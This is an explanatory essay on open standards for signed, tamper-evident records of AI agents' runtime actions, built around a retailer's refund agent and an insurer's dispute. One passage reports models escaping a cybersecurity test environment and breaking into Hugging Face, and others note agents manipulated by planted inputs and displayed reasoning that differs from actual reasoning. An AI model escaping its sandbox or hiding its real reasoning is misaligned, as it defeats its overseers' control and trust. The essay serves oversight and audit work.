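# Open standards for verifiable records of what AI systems do at runtime

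## Why an operator's log is not proof

A runtime record is a structured, signed account of one event in a running AI system, such as a tool call or the application of a policy. An open standard for these records publicly specifies what each one contains, who signs it, and how an outsider can check it without trusting the company that runs the system. Software engineers already have standards for showing where a program came from and how it was built. But the usual evidence of what an AI system does at runtime is still a log file kept by the company whose conduct is in question.

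That company is the *operator*, the organisation that runs the AI system and normally holds its logs. A *relying party* is anyone who must decide whether to believe a record, such as an insurer, regulator, customer or court. A dispute between them can start with an ordinary transaction.

### A $480 refund

Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service agent, a program in which a language model reads messages and calls tools. The retailer's policy lets the agent issue refunds of up to $500 without human approval. A customer complains about a broken camera, and the agent uses the payment tool to refund $480 to the customer's card. A new line in the retailer's log records the time, the agent's identifier, the tool, the amount, the model and policy versions, and the result of the limit check ("allowed").

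Months later, it turns out that the customer never bought a camera. The retailer claims the loss on an insurance policy that covers its agents' mistakes only if a $500 limit was in force. The insurer asks for the log and receives the line. Unless the insurer can assume that the retailer is honest and its software sound, the line shows only what the retailer's database contained on the day of the export, not whether the limit was in force.

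Anyone with write access to that database could have changed the recorded limit from $400 to $500, replaced an untested model's name with an approved one's, or added a human sign-off that nobody gave. They could also have deleted the record of a second refund made to the same customer an hour later. Some of these edits would contradict outside evidence, because the card company has its own record of the amount and the date. But the claim depends on the limit check, which leaves no trace outside the retailer's systems. A regulator looking into a whole quarter's refunds would worry more about missing entries than about altered ones.

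Old entries can also be changed without any fraud, by a database migration or a careless clean-up script. An honest retailer then has trouble proving that its log is true, because a forged one would look exactly the same. *Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* (2026), a proposed standard known as OVERT, describes the same problem, in which investigators have to reconstruct incidents from logs that the operator controls.

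### The building blocks

Cryptography has no single remedy for this. It has several tools, and each closes one gap and leaves another open.

A *cryptographic hash* is a function that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and finding two inputs with the same output should take more computation than anyone can perform. Changing 480 to 430 in the refund record produces an entirely different hash. So does writing "480.00" instead of "480", which is why a standard has to fix a *canonical form*, the single agreed byte sequence for a piece of data. An insurer who received the hash on the day of the refund can detect any later edit to the record. If the insurer first receives the hash together with the log, it can't be used to detect earlier edits, because the retailer could have edited the record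 and hashed it again.

A *digital signature* on a record is made with a private key that the signer keeps secret. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly the bytes in that record. Once the retailer has signed the refund record and handed it over, it can hardly deny that the record is its own. But the retailer can still sign a false record, or alter a true one that it has not yet shown to anyone and sign it again.

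In a *hash chain*, each record's hash also covers the hash before it. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th record and H the hash function, then *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ). Altering the refund record changes its hash and every later one, and deleting the second refund breaks the chain at that point. But the retailer holds all the records and can recompute the whole chain, probably in seconds. Others can detect this from the chain only if one of them already holds an original hash from the point of the change or later.

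A *Merkle tree* does a similar job with much shorter proofs. It is built by hashing the records, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. Suppose there are eight records and the refund is the last. To show that the refund is included under a given root, the retailer supplies three hashes: that of the seventh record, the joint hash of the fifth and sixth, and the joint hash of the first four. The insurer combines them in that order with the hash of the refund record and compares the result with the root, without seeing any other customer's record. A proof for a million records needs about twenty hashes. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample proof of this shape, with eight entries and three hashes. It is the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for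 SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), on which several of the newer proposals build.

An outside service creates a *trusted timestamp* by signing a record's hash together with the current time. This shows that the record existed by then, so the retailer cannot make up a record after the dispute begins and backdate it to the day of the refund. But the retailer could still have had two versions timestamped that day, one with a $400 limit and one with a $500 limit, and later shown only the one that helped its case.

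An *append-only log* that outsiders can read makes that trick risky. New entries go at the end, and nobody can remove or reorder old ones without detection. A *transparency service* keeps such a log and proves what is in it. When the retailer registers its refund record, the service returns a signed proof of registration, which the insurer can check offline. If the retailer registers both versions, an auditor who reads the log will find both. The service might still show the insurer one version of the log and the regulator another, which is called *equivocation*. An independent party called a *witness* makes this detectable by countersigning the log's state.

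Even a perfect log doesn't prove that its records are true. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", which here is the retailer. If the retailer registered a false refund record, the log would preserve it just as it would a true one. The retailer may also register some records and withhold others, so the second refund might never appear in the log.

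Checking whether the record was true when the system made it requires a different kind of tool. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates running code and the data it uses from the machine's owner. *Hardware attestation* is a statement of which code the TEE loaded, with a signature that traces back to the processor's own key. If the retailer runs its limit check inside a TEE, the insurer can compare the attested hash of the checking program with the hash of a program it has reviewed. The hashes would differ if the retailer were running a laxer program. However, the insurer has to trust the chip maker, and the retailer can still give the reviewed program false inputs, such as an order for a camera that nobody bought.

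### Who has reason to distrust whom

| Party | Part in the refund | Why someone might doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The retailer, which runs the agent and keeps the log | Its insurance claim depends on what the log shows |
| Agent | The program that called the payment tool | Its generated account of its own actions can be wrong, and a customer's message may have manipulated it |
| Model provider | The company whose model the agent uses | It may have changed the model, and it gains if the retailer's instructions take the blame |
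| Transparency service | Registers the refund record | The retailer may be paying it, and it could equivocate |
| Verifier | The software or firm that checks signatures and proofs | If the retailer chose it, it may pass records that it should reject |
| Relying party | The insurer, the regulator or the customer | The insurer saves money by finding fault, and any of them might leak private data |

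The retailer may distrust the insurer too, so a standard has to protect both. It can protect the retailer fairly completely against forgery. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the other parties do not need to trust auditors or relying parties. As long as the retailer controls its signing key, the insurer cannot "frame" it for a $900 refund that it never recorded. Confidentiality is harder to protect because the transparency service sees whatever the retailer submits. A cautious retailer would therefore submit a hash of the record and keep the customer's details in its own systems.

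The verifier is easy to overlook because it is often just a library or a web page. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* treats it as a separate role. An "attester" produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. The insurer can act as its own verifier or hire one, but it should not take the verdict from a product that the retailer selected. A single vendor might well sell the retailer the software that captures events, the log that stores them and the tool that checks them, which would leave very few of the six parties independent. OVERT rules out the extreme case, in which the operator vouches for itself.

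### What makes a standard open

To check the refund record itself, the insurer needs the rules for reading it and permission to use them. Definitions of "open standard" agree on most of what this takes. One widely adopted version, the Free Software Foundation Europe's *Open Standards*, requires a format that anyone may inspect and use, with no dependence on closed formats and no legal clauses that limit its use. Development must be independent of any single vendor and open to competitors. The format must also have several complete implementations from competing vendors, or one that is equally available to everybody.

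Definitions of an open standard differ on patents. The UK Government's *Open Standards principles* (2018) require a royalty-free licence that the owner cannot revoke unless the user breaches its conditions. *Affirmation of the Modern Paradigm for Standards* (Housley, Mills and colleagues, 2013), written on behalf of five bodies including the World Wide Web Consortium and the IEEE Standards Association, requires that no one party dominate a standard's development but accepts "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" patent terms, which can include a fee. This difference is tolerable for many technologies but matters more for runtime records, because one retailer makes the record while an insurer, a regulator and a customer's lawyer may each need to check it, and those who doubt the record would have to pay any fee on checking. Royalty-free licensing is therefore the better test of openness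 for these records.

Requiring more than one implementation also helps test whether the public text is complete. If two teams that share no code both read the refund record and reach the same verdict, the text probably contains everything a verifier needs. With a single implementation, some of the rules may exist only in its source code. New formats cannot meet this requirement at first, and FSFE makes an allowance for "emerging standards" that don't. It also advises adopters to use only fully open standards where failure would have serious consequences. This advice is hard to apply to the 2026 proposals because they are new, but their records may have to withstand challenges in court.

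A proprietary format defeats the purpose of a verifiable record. Suppose only the logging vendor's software can read the refund record. The insurer opens the file and sees a green tick, but it now has to trust a company that the retailer pays instead of the retailer itself. If that company closes, nobody can check the record. When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would host TRACE, a specification for hardware-attested records, it quoted Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, the company that contributed the specification. He said such a standard requires evidence that is "portable, independently verifiable and not controlled by the vendor producing it". OPAQUE sells products in this market, but the argument does not depend on that. A vendor can still keep the program that captures the events closed, as long as outsiders have everything they need to check its output.

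### Two words with two meanings

The specifications use "receipt" in different senses. In SCITT, a receipt is the transparency service's signed proof that it has registered something. In OVERT, the signed receipts are the runtime evidence itself, and Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, likewise calls a TRACE record a tamper-resistant receipt for an agent's activity. A retailer that offers "a receipt for the refund" might therefore mean its own signed account of the refund, or an outside party's proof that it registered that account on a certain day. From here on, *runtime record* means the account of the event, and *log receipt* means the transparency service's proof.

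"Attestation" is more confusing still, because it has two official meanings, both quoted by Birkholz and colleagues. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses it for a digital signature over measurements stored securely in hardware, which the requester then validates. The standards body ISO uses it for a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. A processor can produce the first kind without human involvement, but the second involves judgement and is closer to what an auditor does after examining the retailer's refund controls. "Attested refund limit" in a sales brochure could mean either. Below, *hardware attestation* always has the first meaning, and the second is called an auditor's or a company's signed declaration.

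### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Tamper-evident logging is much older than AI agents, but software now decides at scale to take actions that used to need an employee, who could testify about them. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry in a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how agents could log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to tie those actions back to a human's authorisation. NIST had no answer to recommend. By November, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the responses and still invited more. Booth and colleagues also put agents inside enterprises first and left public-facing ones for possible later rounds, so the retailer's refund agent may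 have to wait. The EU's AI Act adds pressure by requiring high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The sponsors of these standards now cite the incident. In a statement that Poireault quotes, OPAQUE concluded that written policies and sandbox settings do not by themselves prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did. That is right, but the case is better evidence that controls fail than that logs are misleading, because OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. A retailer with an insurance claim at stake has less reason to volunteer that its actual limit was $400.

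## Decide what the record must prove, and against whom

The retailer could respond to its insurer by signing every refund record from now on. The signatures would establish who issued each record, but not whether the $500 limit was in force. Before choosing any cryptography, standards writers have to decide which claim a record should support and whose dishonesty it should guard against.

### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

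The weakest claim is that *nobody has altered the record* since a certain moment. Proving it requires a hash of the record that someone other than the suspected forger has held since then.

To show that *a named party signed it*, a record needs a digital signature and a reliable link between the key and the party. The link is harder to establish, because a valid signature shows only that someone with access to the key used it. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF but not adopted as a standard, requires the operator to register its key with the transparency service, under its own name, before sending any records. The draft grades identity evidence at three levels. At the lowest, the record names the agent and the operator, and the registered key matches. The middle level adds the permissions that the agent's access token carried at the time.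 The highest adds a credential that traces the agent's authority back to the person or organisation it acted for.

Proving the claim *it existed by a given time* requires an outside timestamp or a log receipt. Either one gives a latest possible date for the record but doesn't establish when the event happened. Emirdag's format has separate fields for when the action finished, when the operator's software captured it and when the transparency service admitted it. Only the last comes from outside the retailer. The service must reject a record captured more than 300 seconds before submission. This rule catches slow systems, but the retailer can evade it by falsifying the capture time, which its own software supplies.

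Completeness is the claim that *nothing is missing* from a declared scope, such as all refunds by this agent in March. Consecutive numbering helps, and Emirdag's verification procedure fails any record whose number does not directly follow the previous one. However, if the retailer's software skips the second refund before giving it a number, the next record takes that number and there is no gap. Emirdag argues that a gap would reveal suppression even by a compromised capture program, but that is true only if the program drops the record after numbering it. Completeness therefore also needs either a capture point that every refund must pass through or an outside list to compare the records with.

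To prove that *the named model and policy ran*, a record needs hardware attestation or a mathematical proof that the computation took place. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) shows how much a prototype can prove without either. The prototype hashes the policy text that its evaluator runs, so a caller can't attach a strict policy's label to a lax policy's decision. But anyone who replaces the prototype can sign whatever they like, and the model name in the record is whatever the caller supplied. An earlier version advertised zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Beshane removed them because the proof circuit was a dummy with no connection to the policy decisions. A buyer who checked only that a proof was valid would have missed this.

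The strongest claim is that *the decision was right*, and no signature can establish it. To check a signature, a verifier needs the record's bytes, the signature and the public key. Suppose the retailer's order database lists a camera purchase. The agent reads the entry and issues the refund, and the retailer signs the record. The bytes are the same whether the customer really bought the camera or a fraudster planted the entry, so the check can't distinguish a right refund from a wrong one. Hardware attestation doesn't change this, because the attested program would have correctly found that 480 is less than 500. Whether the refund was right also depends on the retailer's refund terms and on consumer law, which people can interpret differently. Emirdag's definition of evidence excludes the "correctness, legality, or commercial merit" of the action. A good record can show which inputs the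 agent had, so that a human reviewer can judge the decision on the facts available at the time.

A stronger claim does not automatically include the weaker ones. Hardware attestation of the limit check on the $480 refund does not show whether the second refund is in the log. A standard should therefore let a record list each claim separately, because a single label such as "verified" would hide which claims the record supports.

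### Five adversaries

Emirdag's threat model covers four kinds of tampering: fabricating records, suppressing them, changing them and falsifying their timestamps. How hard each is depends on who attempts it.

An *outside intruder* usually wants to erase traces. If the intruder reaches only the log, a hash stored elsewhere exposes the edit. An intruder who controls the software that creates the records is more dangerous. Emirdag requires operators to keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key, and counts this as protection against a compromised capture program. The module stops the intruder from stealing the key, but it will still sign any false record the capture program sends it.

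A *dishonest employee* starts with legitimate access. The usual defence is to divide the work, so that the person who can change the refund limit can't also use the signing key or administer the log. This fails if one administrator controls everything. Beshane explicitly excludes that case, in which someone replaces the code, keys, logs and verifier's settings together.

The *operator* can do whatever its employees can do, and it can also decide what the software records. The retailer might configure the agent to write "limit: $500" on every refund while enforcing no limit. Internal controls don't protect against this, because the retailer sets them. Only evidence from outside its control helps, such as a log receipt, the card company's records or hardware attestation. Emirdag says that if one company runs both the agent and the transparency service, the guarantees of tamper-evidence are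 "void".

The *agent* is an unusual adversary because it can mislead without intending to, through error or a customer's manipulation. Emirdag leaves such manipulation out of scope, which is reasonable, since a record of a manipulated refund can still be accurate. But the agent must not write its own record or be able to reach the payment tool without going through the capture point. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) point out in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, another IETF draft, that the reasoning an agent displays may differ from the reasoning that produced its action. A signed copy of the displayed reasoning proves only that the model generated that text.

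Finally, a *dishonest log keeper* could drop records or show different versions of the log to different people. It cannot forge the retailer's signature, and anyone who kept an earlier log receipt can expose a rewritten history. But if the keeper and the retailer cooperate, they can invent or suppress records without being detected by anyone who relies on that keeper's receipts alone. Emirdag calls this "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system". A witness makes the fraud harder because the two would have to recruit a third party.

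The table lists what the insurer would need before accepting each claim about the refund, assuming that only the adversary named at the top is dishonest.

| Claim | Intruder | Employee | Retailer | Agent | Log keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered the record | Hash stored out of the intruder's reach | Hash stored out of the employee's reach | An outsider's copy of the hash from that day | No write access to the log for the agent | The retailer's signature |
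| The retailer signed it | Key in a hardware module and a secure capture point | Separate control of keys and records | Key registered in the retailer's name beforehand | No access to the signing key for the agent | The retailer's signature |
| It existed by that day | Outside timestamp | Outside timestamp | Outside timestamp | Outside timestamp | Timestamp from a second service |
| No refund is missing | Numbered records with copies elsewhere | A capture point that the employee cannot switch off | The card company's list of refunds | No payment route around the capture point | Saved log receipts and a witness |
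| The named model and policy ran | Hardware attestation | Hardware attestation | Hardware attestation of a program the insurer has reviewed | A limit check that runs outside the agent | Hardware attestation, which the keeper cannot forge |
| The refund was right | Investigation | Investigation | Investigation | Investigation | Investigation |

The retailer's column is the most expensive, and it is also the one that matters in the insurance dispute.

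### The legal minimum in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets a low minimum for systems it classes as high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, such systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to spotting situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and letting its users monitor its operation. The Act lists specific contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

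Two other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs. A "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts a matching duty on "deployers", the organisations that use a system under their own authority. A retailer that bought its refund agent would be a deployer, while one that built its own would be both.

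Probably neither duty applies to the refund agent. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Refunds for cameras don't resemble any of these. But if the retailer let the same agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent might be assessing credit, and the logging rules could apply.

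They do not apply to anyone yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The preamble gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

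### Does the law require tamper-evidence?

Article 12 does not mention signatures, hashes or protection against the operator. Articles 19 and 26(6) require companies to keep the logs, and one can fairly argue that a company which rewrites a log has not kept it. But that duty does not require the company to be able to prove that it hasn't altered the log. Article 15, on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, which does not cover a retailer editing its own database.

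The Act relies on inspections and penalties instead. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office directly supervises some systems, including many whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the office's officials can order a company to retain data and can seal records during an inspection. The office can also fine companies for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These powers should deter forgery, but sealing a database preserves only what is in it when the inspectors arrive.

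Proposed standards sometimes make the law sound stricter than it is. Emirdag summarises Article 12 as "tamper-resistant logging", which is not in the text. Birkholz and colleagues say in their draft on agent conversations that every framework they surveyed requires some protection against unauthorised changes to logs. Yet the explicit requirements they list under that heading come from four other sources, including the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, and the US government's rules for cloud services. Because the retailer takes card payments, its strictest duty to protect logs may well come from the card industry. But a ban on unauthorised changes does not give an insurer a way to detect changes that the retailer itself authorises.

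### The standards behind the Act

Technical standards could add what the Act leaves out. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft by June 2026. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The European standards body CEN plans to publish both in mid-2027. The international standard supplies the technical groundwork, and the European one ties it to the Act.

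The European standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027, according to CEN's listing, *AI trustworthiness framework*. That is only about six months before the first logging duties begin. The European Commission must then review the standard before citing it in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Only after that citation can a company that follows the standard be legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act.

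The European draft has a clause on log protection, and its explanation of traceability goes further than Article 12. It says the logs should contain enough for an authority or the provider to check that the system ran as the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. That is close to the claim that the named model and policy ran, which an editable log cannot prove if the operator is dishonest. The draft also requires that, where harm would be irreversible, logs be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The 2025 draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has clauses on security, privacy and third-party access, but no clause heading mentions tamper-evidence. Adopting the standard may therefore not enable an outsider to detect a rewritten log.

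### Are ordinary logs enough?

There is a good case that most systems need nothing more than logs with access controls. Few events ever lead to a dispute. When one does, employees can testify, and they face penalties for lying to a court or regulator. Access controls and backups protect logs from most intruders and many dishonest employees. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, uses familiar tools such as a log of the model's inputs and outputs, experiment tracking and version control for data. The introduction to the CEN draft of ISO/IEC 24970 warns that logging already adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. Signed records also require protecting keys and paying an outside service. They can leak information too. Emirdag concedes that the headers alone show when and how often an agent acts.

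This is right for debugging, and for relying parties who already trust the operator. It isn't enough for the insurer, because the retailer decides who has access to its log. The insurer can't fix this later, because a hash has to be deposited on the day of the refund, not after the dispute begins. The retailer therefore has to decide in advance which records might matter.

Slowdown is also a weaker objection to signed records than it looks. On an Apple laptop chip, Beshane measured about 0.14 milliseconds for a typical policy decision with a signed record, against less than a thousandth of a millisecond for the decision alone. Forcing each record onto the disk before replying, so that it survives a crash, raised this to 16 milliseconds and cut capacity from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. That capacity would be far too low for a busy content filter, but a customer waiting for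 a refund would not notice the delay.

The retailer could do even less by keeping its ordinary log, building a Merkle tree over the day's records each night and sending the root to an outsider. It could still alter a record before the tree is built, and the root would not show whether the records were true or complete. But the root would reveal the edit that the insurer fears most, a change to the limit months after the refund. Beshane's prototype built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds, so this seems worth doing for any system that moves money.

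### Choosing the weakest sufficient claim

An adopter can work through the choice in this order:

1. Name the relying party and the decision it has to make.
2. Describe the false or missing record that would change that decision, and who would gain from it.
3. Set aside whatever independent evidence already settles.
4. Pick the weakest claim that would expose the falsehood, with a mechanism that works against the person who gains.
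5. Compare the cost with the amount at stake. If it is too high, accept a weaker claim and write down what remains unproven.

The insurer must decide whether to pay for a $480 loss, and the main risk is that the retailer changed the recorded limit after the fraud came to light. The card company's records don't include the limit, so the insurer needs an outside timestamp on a refund record that does. This is probably enough. A retailer could still cheat by writing a false limit into every record from the start, or by preparing two versions of the record on the day of the refund, but few would go to that trouble over $480. An insurer covering a million refunds a year has more to lose, and could reasonably make hardware attestation a condition of the policy.

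The regulator reviewing a quarter's refunds needs to know that the retailer's records are complete. It should start by comparing them with the card company's list, which already exists and which the retailer cannot edit. A customer whose promised refund never arrives needs to prove only that the agent promised it. If the agent sent a signed confirmation at the time, the customer can show it to the retailer or to a court, and an outside log would add very little.

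## Specify what each record contains and where it is captured

The insurer can read the $500 limit from the refund's record only if the record has a place for it. Two of the drafts discussed below have no field designed for a spending limit on refunds. A retailer could follow either draft fully and sign every record, and still be unable to answer the insurer's main question.

### The refund's record, field by field

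The table shows one possible record of the $480 refund. The retailer signs the whole record, but the third column lists the party a reader must trust for each value.

| Field | Value for the refund | Asserted by | Who else can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and sequence number | A unique ID; number 51,377 | Retailer | Anyone who holds the neighbouring records can check the order |
| Time | 14 March, 10:32:07 UTC | Retailer's clock | The payment company, which has its own time for the refund |
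| Agent | The refund agent's ID | Retailer | The payment company, if the agent has its own credential there |
| Principal (the party the agent acts for) | The retailer | Retailer | The payment company, which knows whose account paid |
| Delegated authority | A token permitting refunds until 11:00 | The server that issued the token | Anyone with that server's public key, if it signs its tokens |
| Model identity | Name and version | Retailer, usually repeating the model provider's reply | The model provider |
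| Policy version | Version 12, limit $500, digest of the text | Retailer | Anyone with the text can match it to the digest, but not confirm that it ran |
| Verdict | Allowed | Retailer's limit check | Anyone can compare 480 with 500 |
| Tool called | Refund, $480 | Retailer's capture point | The payment company |
| Digest of the input | Hash of the request to the tool | Retailer | Anyone who holds the request |
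| Digest of the output | Hash of the tool's reply | Retailer | The payment company, which sent the reply |
| Outcome | Pending, with a reference number | Payment company, as the retailer reports it | The payment company and the customer's bank |
| Human approval | Not required | Retailer | Anyone with the policy text; a real approval could carry the manager's own signature |
| Link to the previous record | Hash of record 51,376 | Retailer | Anyone who holds record 51,376 |

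The payment company's reference number is probably the most useful entry for an outsider. The insurer can use it to ask that company for the amount, date and card without relying on the retailer. Emirdag's format has a list for such references, but it may be empty.

The principal is the retailer, because the agent spends the retailer's money on the retailer's authority. It is easy to name the customer by mistake, because the customer starts the conversation.

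A verdict of "allowed" is of little use without the figures behind it. Emirdag's record has 34 fields, but none is meant for the amount or the verdict. The record would capture the amount only in a digest of the tool's input, unless the retailer also wrote it in an optional summary. The retailer would have to put the limit in an optional field meant for shopping agents' price ceilings. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), another individual IETF draft, defines a verdict and a list of policy identifiers but no amount, limit or policy version. Digests keep private text out of the record, but they are useful only to someone who still has the original. The record should therefore include, in plain text, any figures that a relying party must have.

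The hash or signature must also cover these fields. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for its agent governance toolkit, includes optional fields for the approver, the policy version and a digest of the action's arguments. In version 1.0, the hash of each entry omits all three, so someone could change the approver's name without breaking the hash chain. Microsoft warns implementers about this and plans to cover the fields in version 1.1. But the list of hashed fields also omits the policy decision, and Microsoft doesn't include that in its warning. Until that changes, a retailer could copy the decision into the free-form data field, which the hash does cover.

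The admission time raises a similar problem. Emirdag's field for it stays empty until the transparency service admits the record. By then the retailer has signed the record, and filling in the field would invalidate the signature. The admission time belongs in the log receipt, where the draft also puts it.

The outcome may not be final when the retailer signs. The payment tool's reply often means only that the payment company accepted the request, and the bank could still reject it. Emirdag allows five outcomes, including "pending confirmation" and "reversed", so the retailer can write a second record later and link it to the first. Hardware attestation doesn't establish the final outcome either. According to IETF's *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems*, current attestation frameworks provide assurance about a system but don't address whether it performed a claimed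 action.

A crash can also leave a refund unrecorded if the capture software writes the record only after the payment. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) proposes writing a record before the payment that ties a verdict of allow, deny or challenge to the exact bytes of the request. A paired record, written after the payment, then closes the first. *Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026) concentrates on what the agent did. With records from before and after the payment, an auditor who finds an "allow" with no closing record knows to look for a crash or a suppressed outcome.

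Writing the verdict first also keeps a record of refusals. If the agent tries to refund $900 and the limit check blocks it, no money moves and the payment company has no record of the attempt. Regular refusals like this are some of the best everyday evidence that the limit works.

### How much should one record cover?

Suppose the agent makes six model calls and four tool calls to settle the camera complaint. The tool calls look up the customer, look up the order, issue the refund and send a confirmation email. At a million such conversations a year, keeping one record per model call produces six million records, one per tool call produces four million, and one per conversation produces one million.

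Chueayen's format records model calls, which suits a gateway that controls which prompts reach a model. But each record covers only the request and the gateway's decision, not the model's reply, so it would show neither that the model requested a refund nor that the retailer's software issued one. Tool-call records capture the refund but omit what the customer wrote and what the agent promised in reply, which a customer with a missing refund needs as evidence.

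The draft on agent conversations by Birkholz and colleagues puts the whole exchange into one record. Its entries are messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning, and system events such as a change of permissions. An identifier can link each tool call to its result. Recording the whole exchange gives an investigator the context that the smaller units lack, and it makes a planted instruction easier to spot because the record includes the tool's reply. The record also includes the customer's private details.

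A long conversation creates a window for tampering too. Under the draft, software that builds a record as it goes must wait until the end or a defined checkpoint to sign, and nobody can detect a change made before signing. If a complaint runs over two days, the retailer should set a checkpoint immediately after the refund. Because the draft originated in coding agents, it has fields for working directories and edited lines of code but none for a policy verdict. Every time field inside the record is optional, and remains so in the August version. The first version does require a start time in a summary, but that summary sits in a header that the signature doesn't cover. A retailer using this format should therefore make the times inside the record compulsory.

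Emirdag records only "material actions". An action is material if it meets at least one of five tests:

- it transfers value;
- it creates, changes or ends a contract;
- it accesses, changes or transmits data that regulation protects;
- it produces a decision that materially affects someone's rights or interests;
- it commits another system to something that nobody can easily undo.

Each material action must produce exactly one record. The refund is plainly material. If privacy law protects the customer's details, the two lookups and the email are material too, and this agent would write as many records as if it recorded every tool call. If the retailer decides what is material, it could reduce the number of records by arguing that a lookup isn't. The standard or the insurance policy should instead list the tools that require a record every time the agent uses them.

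For the refund agent, a reasonable choice is one record for each tool call that changes something outside the agent, one for each limit check, and a digest of the conversation so far. The retailer keeps the conversation itself in its own systems. If the retailer had kept it, the lookup that returned a planted order would be visible there.

### Turning the record into bytes

Two programs at the retailer might write the same amount like this:

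```
{"amount":480,"currency":"USD"}
{"currency": "USD", "amount": 480.0}
```

Most software treats these as the same data, but the first is 31 bytes long and the second is 36, so SHA-256 gives two unrelated hashes. If the retailer signed the first and the insurer's software rebuilt the second from a database, the signature check would fail even though the record was genuine.

The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published as RFC 8785, removes such differences. It sorts the field names, strips the spaces and writes numbers as JavaScript does, which turns 480.0 into 480. Applying it to the second line above produces the first.

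Text also causes trouble because some programs write the "ë" in a customer's name directly, while others write `\u00eb`. Chueayen notes that common JSON software differs on this by default. Repeated field names are more dangerous because one program may read the limit in `{"limit":400,"limit":500}` as 400 and another as 500, even though the signed bytes are the same. Chueayen's rules reject any record with repeated field names.

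Two formats that both use "canonical JSON" can still write the same data differently. Chueayen follows the aim of RFC 8785 but not its rules for numbers, and forbids issuers from signing very small or very large numbers that common software writes in different ways. The retailer can avoid most of these differences by storing money as a whole number of cents, 48000, and using no fractions anywhere in the record.

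The main alternative is CBOR, a binary format whose rules for deterministic encoding require the shortest form of each value and a fixed order of fields. CBOR distinguishes types that canonical JSON merges. In hexadecimal, the whole number 480 is `19 01 e0` and the floating-point number 480.0 is `f9 5f 80`, so a standard has to specify which type an amount uses. CBOR can also store raw bytes, so a SHA-256 hash takes 34 bytes, compared with 66 when JSON writes it as hexadecimal text in quotation marks.

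An insurer's lawyer can open a JSON record and read it. Emirdag keeps this advantage by placing canonical JSON inside a signature in COSE, the standard way to sign CBOR data, as does Toraman (2026) in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*. However, Emirdag's schema declares hashes as raw bytes, a type that JSON lacks, and the draft does not specify whether to write them as hexadecimal or in some other way. Two programmers who follow the draft could choose different encodings and get different hashes for the same refund.

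For a single signed record, the simplest precaution is to keep the exact bytes that the retailer signed, so the insurer can check the signature without having to reconstruct them. A canonical form is still needed when two parties compute a hash separately, as when the retailer and the payment company each hash the refund request. For records that people in several professions must read, canonical JSON limited to text and whole numbers seems the better default. CBOR makes more sense for small devices or very high volumes.

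### Fixed or extensible fields

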